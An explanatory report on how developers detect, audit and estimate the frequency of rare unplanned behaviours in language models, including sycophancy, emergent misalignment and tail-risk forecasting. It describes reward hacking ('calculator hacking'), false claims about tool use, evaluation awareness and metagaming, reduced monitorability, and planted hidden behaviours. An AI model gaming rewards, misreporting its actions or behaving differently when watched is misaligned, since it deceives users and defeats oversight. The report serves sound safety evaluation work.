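The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback used to train the update. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used such ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to do well on it. Testing on more users would have made the result more precise without fixing this problem.

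OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later account adds that several changes, involving feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

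Within two days of the update going live, user feedback and internal monitoring showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let concerns about personality, deception or reliability block a release even when the metrics looked good.

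A new test for sycophancy won't detect an unrelated behaviour, such as a model mentioning goblins. Releasing a model to a small group first can reveal problems that nobody has listed, if the group uses it for long enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned those failures into new tests, and then restored access to a limited group.

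### Summarising conversations at scale

Employees can't read millions of conversations, and users have good reasons not to want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic has a language model do most of the reading. Clio works in stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation according to a chosen question, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
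2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them into groups.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The software arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can explore on a map.

To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that involve too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that contain private information. On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

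Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. For instance, it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked innocent, but they came from a network producing spam, and Anthropic then banned the network.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged some conversations about job applications, security-related programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the researchers treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so they would have missed any error that the model and the classifiers shared.

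Habits like the goblins are hard to find this way. If Clio groups conversations by topic, a goblin in some tax advice and another in a Python lesson will be in different groups. An analyst could ask about odd figures of speech instead, but would first need a reason to. Clio can also miss rare behaviour because it removes small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which challenges those protections, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to remove. At that setting, Clio would remove a behaviour found in 40 of 100,000 conversations even if it put all 40 in one group. Anthropic switches off the size limits for safety investigations, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say, Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

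Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, applied the same method to Claude's side of the conversation. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers called for judgement and not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values that each answer expressed, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries", and produced 3,307 different labels. Human reviewers checked a sample and judged 98.8% of its labels accurate.

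The rare labels were the most useful for finding problems. A few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly appeared in about 0.01% of the conversations, or roughly 30 each. Anthropic's safety teams used these labels to find possible jailbreaks, in which users had got round the model's training. The labels may therefore reflect what those users were attempting more than Claude's own dispositions.

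The labels were less useful for identifying sycophancy. In supportive responses to users who had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was sycophancy or a suitable response to what the user cared about. They also warn that a Claude model may label another Claude model's answers as helpful too often. Because the method needs real conversations with the model being examined, developers can't use it before release.

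### Auditing a model before release

Developers can avoid that last limit by reusing conversations from an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated auditor then checked the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on any list. The researchers tested this method on past releases and found that, before GPT-5.1 launched, it would have exposed "calculator hacking", a way of gaming rewards that was new in that model.

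That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the test. The auditor also sees only one new answer per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up as a user and a model respond to each other. The main experiments left out Codex, the product in which employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins. Even with Codex included, an auditor that judged one answer at a time might well have missed them, because a single mention of a goblin is harmless and only the frequency is odd.

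Other auditors write their own prompts and follow up on anything suspicious, so their results depend on the prompts they try. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the response, so a thorough audit needs many subtle variations and can still miss things. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor finds can also depend on the background information it is given. For example, an auditor told to look for deception might find fewer problems of other kinds.

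To find out how much auditors miss, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of such models. Part of its material describes hypothetical models that have learned to exploit errors in their rewards but never mention rewards when asked to explain their behaviour. An auditor who relied on such a model's explanation would not be able to trace the behaviour to its rewards.

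Planted behaviours measure an auditor's success fairly only if the auditor also examines similar models with nothing planted. Otherwise, an auditor that reported a problem in every model would get a perfect score. The fine-tuning method, which adjusts a limited number of a model's parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, passed such a test on pairs of models that differed only in the planted behaviour. Its developers also applied it to two behaviours that nobody had planted: apparent distress in a Gemma model after several turns of conversation, and a Qwen model's false claims to have run code.

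### Comparing versions on the same prompts

A developer can also compare the old and new versions' answers to the same prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a model turned each group into a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 fresh prompts.

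They recorded how often each behaviour appeared and how reliably the claim pointed to the right version. The two measures can differ greatly. One model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, was always the one giving harmful advice when the versions differed, but they differed on only 3.4% of prompts.

The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It detected that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, a real side effect of the training, but it missed the assumption itself because few of the prompts could reveal it.

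Rare habits can escape notice simply because the test set is too small. If a new version mentioned goblins in one answer out of 1,000, a set of 1,000 prompts would produce one such answer on average, and none about 37% of the time. Counting every word across a week of real traffic would be far more sensitive, but it would also produce many false leads because people's questions change from week to week. For example, a popular film about frogs would raise the count of "frog" even if the model's habits had not changed.

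Comparing two models' internals may reveal tendencies that seldom appear in their output. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches for features that one model has and another lacks, and treats them as possible "unknown unknowns" that still need checking by other methods. The approach requires access to the models' weights.

### When narrow training has broad effects

OpenAI found one habit that had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded, but experiments show that the effects of training can spread in stranger ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues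 presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seemed to learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Even the affected model gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but this fell to 6% on a preregistered set of 48.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding wrong answers without giving the model any examples to imitate. The goblins also began with a reward. A reward is only a number, so the broader pattern must have come from what the model had already learned.

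They found a likely source inside GPT-4o by breaking its activations down into millions of features and looking for those that became more active after the bad training. One feature corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It sometimes became more active before tests of the model's answers showed any problem, so it could be useful for monitoring. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open-weight models to web texts about villains and domination.

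Later work makes the effect look less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and could not reproduce the original contrast in its answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

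Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the grader and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned, and that a model may give a bad answer because fine-tuning has made it less capable. They tested eight open-weight models on eight kinds of misbehaviour and excluded questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Researchers have also produced the effect with harmless data, and still disagree about its cause.

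The goblins resemble emergent misalignment in that training in one setting changed behaviour in others. But with the goblins, the rewarded behaviour itself spread, whereas training on insecure code produced a different kind of behaviour. OpenAI's account contains no sign of malice accompanying the goblins. Part of the spread also occurred simply because later models were trained directly on examples containing goblins.

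Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the kind of spread seen in the goblin case. They trained two small models on answers that mentioned goblins, each time under one of 15 system prompts, and did the same for three other behaviours. They measured how narrowly each behaviour stayed in its setting:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

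After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. The gap between the two rates, called narrowness, was only 9.6 points. Behaviours tended to remain limited to the training prompt when that prompt gave the model a character far from its default one, as measured by its activations. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

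Earlier training also affected how narrow the habit stayed. When a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the narrowness of further goblin training under other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI reused goblin-filled answers as training examples without the Nerdy prompt, the habit would have entered the default character directly and, by this account, spread widely. OpenAI's description of the loop doesn't make clear whether it reused answers this way.

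Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread without knowing in advance which habit to look for. During training, they penalised the model for drifting from its original answers under the default prompt. Llama's rate of goblin mentions fell from 50.5% to 6.1% under other prompts but remained at 64.0% under the training prompt. A similar penalty might have kept goblins out of most ChatGPT conversations, but users of the Nerdy personality would still have seen them.

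## How well can the frequency of a behaviour be estimated?

Once a developer has found an unplanned behaviour, it needs to know the behaviour's prevalence, the share of responses or conversations in which it occurs. Common behaviours are easy to count, but rare ones are harder because a sample may contain few cases or none, and because the grader that labels the cases makes mistakes.

Suppose a developer checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no cases of the behaviour. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This limit is about 0.3% for 1,000 conversations and about three in a million for one million conversations.

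A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a product that handled a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would have to check about 30 million conversations.

A handful of cases doesn't give a precise estimate. Ten cases in 100,000 conversations give an estimate of 10 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18. The margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of cases, so it takes about 100 cases to get within 20%.

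The estimate also depends on whether responses, conversations or users are counted. If a habit appears in one response out of 1,000, independently each time, it will appear in about 2% of conversations that contain 20 responses, and most heavy users will eventually see it. A developer who counts responses and calls the habit rare may therefore be right, as may users who call it common because most of them have seen it.

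### When most flags are false

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so an automated grader has to label them. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a grader that catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations will flag the 10 real cases and about 100 false ones. Only about 9% of the flags will be correct, and the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

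The developer can correct for this if it knows the grader's false-positive rate, f, and its sensitivity, s, which is the share of real cases that it catches:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With 110 flags per 100,000, f = 0.1% and s = 100%, this gives the correct rate of 10 per 100,000. But if f is actually 0.09%, the true rate is 20 per 100,000, and if f is 0.11%, it is zero. The developer would have to know the false-positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Checking 1,000 innocent conversations by hand would turn up about one false flag, which is too few to estimate the rate that precisely.

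Having people, or a slower and better grader, read the 110 flagged conversations takes less work. This removes the false cases but doesn't find the ones the first grader missed. If the first grader caught only half of the real cases, a reader would have to go through about 20,000 unflagged conversations to find one it missed. Developers can estimate sensitivity more easily by planting known cases and counting how many the grader catches.

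Comparing two versions of a model only partly solves the problem of false flags. If the grader makes the same mistakes on both, its false flags cancel out of the difference but still add noise. When the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, flags rise only from about 110 to 120 per 100,000. The developer would need about 1.8 million conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, compared with about 235,000 with a perfect grader.

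### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Counting in live traffic also comes too late to affect a release. Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to look for unknown misbehaviour, and the same procedure, called Deployment Simulation, produces a forecast of how common each behaviour will be:

1. The candidate model writes the next response in a random sample of recent conversations.
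2. An automated auditor searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
3. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the graders' instructions, and count how often each behaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of behaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about using tools. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, API use and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT conversations.

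Because the graders stay the same, step 4 checks the simulation and not the graders. If 90% of a grader's flags are false both in the simulation and after release, the forecast will look excellent, although neither the predicted nor the measured rate will be close to the true rate. A low flag rate limits the problem, since a grader can't wrongly flag more conversations than it flags in total. The rarest category had a measured rate of 2.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, so that grader's false-positive rate must have been at most about that, though most of its flags could still have been false.

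### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict the direction of change in how common a behaviour was. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

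These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases are combined from three releases, and all concern disallowed content because the Challenging Prompts don't cover the other behaviours. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were on extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation still looks better, and being unable to detect a change is a serious flaw in a test, but the simulation's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

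Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some of the behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast based on which ones are usually common would get a high correlation.

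Overall, the simulation did not beat a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two forecasts were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

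| Flags per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The top row shows why the method is useful. Lying about tools more than tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly and the "no change" forecast missed entirely. The results in the next two rows cancelled out that success. The scoring gives most weight to common behaviours with large errors, so a few categories decided the result. Excluding the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have beaten the "no change" forecast on average.

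The researchers had registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterwards, without having looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the "no change" forecast much more accurate and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

OpenAI stresses that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on those behaviours, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be. On the other nine behaviours, the simulation had the smaller error only three times. A developer would do well to treat the old rate as the default and a large predicted change as a reason to investigate.

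In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour provides both the best evidence for the method and its worst failure. The audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that it would become rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

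To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched the rates in real use, but theirs didn't. This mismatch, rather than changes in what users asked, caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to run the model differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. Their explanation seems plausible for a habit that depends on how the browser tool behaves, but they have not yet published forecasts showing that the correction worked.

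Changes in how people use a model still affect the measured rates. Rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. Replaying the same conversation openings with both model versions separates these effects from changes in the model.

The audit for new behaviours also has a limit. The researchers calculated that about 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out new misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000. At that rate they would expect 20 cases, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the auditor notices any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. Ten strange answers among 700,000 are easy to overlook, and the only new behaviour available to test the auditor, calculator hacking, was relatively common. OpenAI puts the limit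 for measuring known behaviours at about one in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers can try a weaker version of this method with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The estimated frequencies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to rank behaviours roughly by frequency, but not to reliably detect a 50% increase in how often one occurs.

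### Does the model know it is being tested?

A forecast is also wrong if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

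This shows what a model can recognise when asked, which isn't the same as what it considers while answering, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how it is being overseen. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 62–76% of evaluations designed to test alignment. Because the measures agree, replayed chats are unlikely to be distorted in the way those evaluations may be.

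Programming agents are harder to replay, because their behaviour depends on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. When a third model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

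OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model received about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Some of that drop could come from the graders. In the ChatGPT study, the misalignment graders read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's monitorability (how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning) has decreased. A grader that depends on reasoning will miss more cases when the model writes less of it down, so the measured rate will fall even if the behaviour hasn't changed.

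The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness. The news site Transformer reported that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher still because it puts less of its reasoning into words. Replayed conversations contain fewer signs of an evaluation, which makes them more useful for a model like Astra than they were for GPT-5.2. But the 5% figures are for GPT-5.2 and may not hold for Astra.

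### Testing for a change

Developers and auditors often only need to know whether the rate of a behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. An auditor gives the same prompts to the old and new models, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, and tests whether the two sets of scores could have come from the same distribution.

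An auditor would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but an ordinary significance test doesn't permit this. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the auditor repeats it after every batch of answers, the overall chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Richter and colleagues solve this with a betting game. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches to tell the models' scores apart, then bets on the next ones. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

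(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest change the auditor will accept. If the models differ by no more than ε, no strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So the auditor can check as often as she likes and raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

If the network gained 0.1 on every prompt and the tolerance were zero, the wealth would pass 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would take about 67 prompts. In practice, gains vary from prompt to prompt, so tests take longer.

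Choosing the tolerance requires judgement. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, and used that distance, 0.0038, as a strict limit. For translation, they set the limit at the change that adding worked examples to the prompt would cause.

They tested the method on versions of three small models that they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 answers, it detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and the false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. It also detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, which had become more toxic as a side effect. One of these, whose training included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to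 refuse less.

A standard test repeated after every batch raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs (2 of 24) for two of the three models. The betting test's highest rate for any model was 4.2% (1 of 24). A difference of one false alarm per model is weak evidence, so the case for the betting test rests almost entirely on its mathematical guarantee.

The test suits common behaviours. Richter and colleagues say that it isn't designed for isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger. It can also miss changes in rare behaviours. If a behaviour doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the distance between the two sets of yes-or-no scores is at most 0.0001, far below even the strict tolerance of 0.0038. Setting the tolerance to zero would make the change detectable in principle, but only with an enormous number of prompts.

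A test that detects no change does not show how large a change it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by calibrating the test. One check compares two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Another trains a model on known amounts of harmful material and checks that the measured change increases with the amount. Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

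The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources or influence than its task needed. When a model was compared with itself, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a false difference, as expected at the 5% level. The smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Improving the grader would hardly help, because it contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

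Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful, and measured how much less often it gave the desired answer to the resource questions than a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
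| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but the same weights produced a change of 30 points when Kaplan turned reasoning off. Kaplan suggests that reasoning hides a change in disposition, and the model's activations, which shifted steadily as the share of harmful answers rose, support this explanation. Whatever the cause, a product that turns reasoning off to save money will show the behaviour at a different rate than the developer measured with reasoning on. The evidence comes from one small reasoning model whose drift Kaplan induced on purpose, so the size of the gap in commercial models is unknown.

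The reasoning setting can also change without the user's knowledge. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model whose answers shifted although its version name stayed the same and Anthropic promised fixed weights and configuration in its documentation. The model used its reasoning stage in 59% of runs in June, but in every run when the researchers later tried to restore the June set-up. One component of its bias had halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. Studies that track a model over time should record the date of each test as well as the model's name, and repeat a few fixed reference questions.

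### Forecasting what is too rare to see

None of these methods can measure a behaviour that never appears in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get information from prompts that don't seem to produce the behaviour. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it will show the behaviour. A prompt that fails to produce the behaviour 100 times in a row might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

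The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the highest of these probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test set to the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. That reduces −log p by a third. Two further reductions of a third give 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Prompts that would probably never produce the behaviour in a small test can therefore be used to predict one that produces it about once in 60 tries.

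This extrapolation depends on three assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, the test set must be large enough to reach the region where the line is straight, and the line must stay straight beyond it. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, which are likely when people adapt their prompts to get round a model's refusals. The estimate is also uncertain because the line is fitted to only ten points.

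The researchers tested forecasts on Claude models, mostly with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Across all settings, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, much smaller than the one needed to go from a test set to billions of messages.

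A behaviour's probability on the worst prompt differs from its prevalence, which is an average across prompts. A developer might care about the worst prompt when even one dangerous answer is unacceptable, but the average matters more for a harmless habit. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one case in n responses, which can be high even if no single prompt is risky. If a model answers a million prompts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is about 63%.

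Measuring such small probabilities by brute force takes thousands of responses per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its responses, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

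estimated rate = average of (probability under original / probability under altered) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's activations, so only developers can use it on closed models.

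Angell and colleagues also show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. When they took Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Grader error is a serious worry, since a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. But the same grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3, so its error rate on answers like Olmo's can't be much above one in 50,000. Small, innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate in use.

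*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from a model's outputs alone, by splitting the event into a series of less rare steps. To estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long answer, for example, the researchers might find the length that 10% of answers exceed, then look among similar prompts for the length that 10% of those answers exceed, and so on. Three steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 responses, they estimated the rate of severe cases in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts are sequences of tokens that software picks using another model's internal map of its vocabulary, not messages from users. The researchers warn that the results can be used to compare models but don't estimate how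 common a behaviour is in deployment.

### Counting preferences and memories

Deployment Simulation can be applied to a property only if a grader can recognise that property in a response, which is hard for preferences and memory-like responses. OpenAI's statement that the method could be applied to "any deployment-time model property" needs this qualification.

Showing a preference takes a set of choices, whereas a single answer can contain a lie. Ordinary users seldom give a chatbot a choice of tasks, but a developer could look for conversations in which they do, such as a request to start with whichever of two jobs the model likes, and replay each one with the jobs in both orders. The grader would record which job the model picked instead of judging whether the answer was bad. There may be too few such conversations, in which case the developer would have to add choices to other real conversations,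 and heavier editing would make them look more like tests.

The betting test can miss a change in behaviour if the score is poorly chosen. If the score is whether the model picked the first option, a complete reversal of its preferences could leave the average at 50%. Scoring whether it picked the more creative task would be better, but changes can still cancel out. Because the test pools all the prompts, a new version that picks poems more often and stories less often might have the same overall distribution of scores. To detect this, the auditor would have to test each kind of task separately and allow for the higher chance of a false alarm from running several tests.

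The forecasting method already comes closer to measuring preferences. Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down, under many different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 0.5. A developer with operators' real system prompts could forecast how often one would reverse a preference the model usually shows. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

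Kaplan's method would need the least adaptation of these. The developer could replace the questions about resources with pairs of tasks, and provide the known doses by training a model to favour one kind of task in 10%, 25% or 50% of examples. The developer could then report, for instance, that a preference for creative work had changed by less than five points, rather than only that no change was found. Evaluation awareness would remain a concern because a list of forced choices looks like a test, although in Kaplan's data the questions that looked most like tests drifted at least as much as the others.

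Memory-like responses raise a different problem because their cause often lies outside the model. A realistic replay would need the user's saved notes, past chats and connected files as they stood at the time. Tests usually use artificial data instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations before releasing its customer-service agents. The simulation replaces tools that store information with artificial responses, so it never tests whether the agent retrieves the right customer's data.

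To protect privacy, Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from the conversations before replaying them in Deployment Simulation. This also makes it harder to estimate how often a model leaks names, because a grader would need those details to distinguish a leaked name from one that was already in the context.

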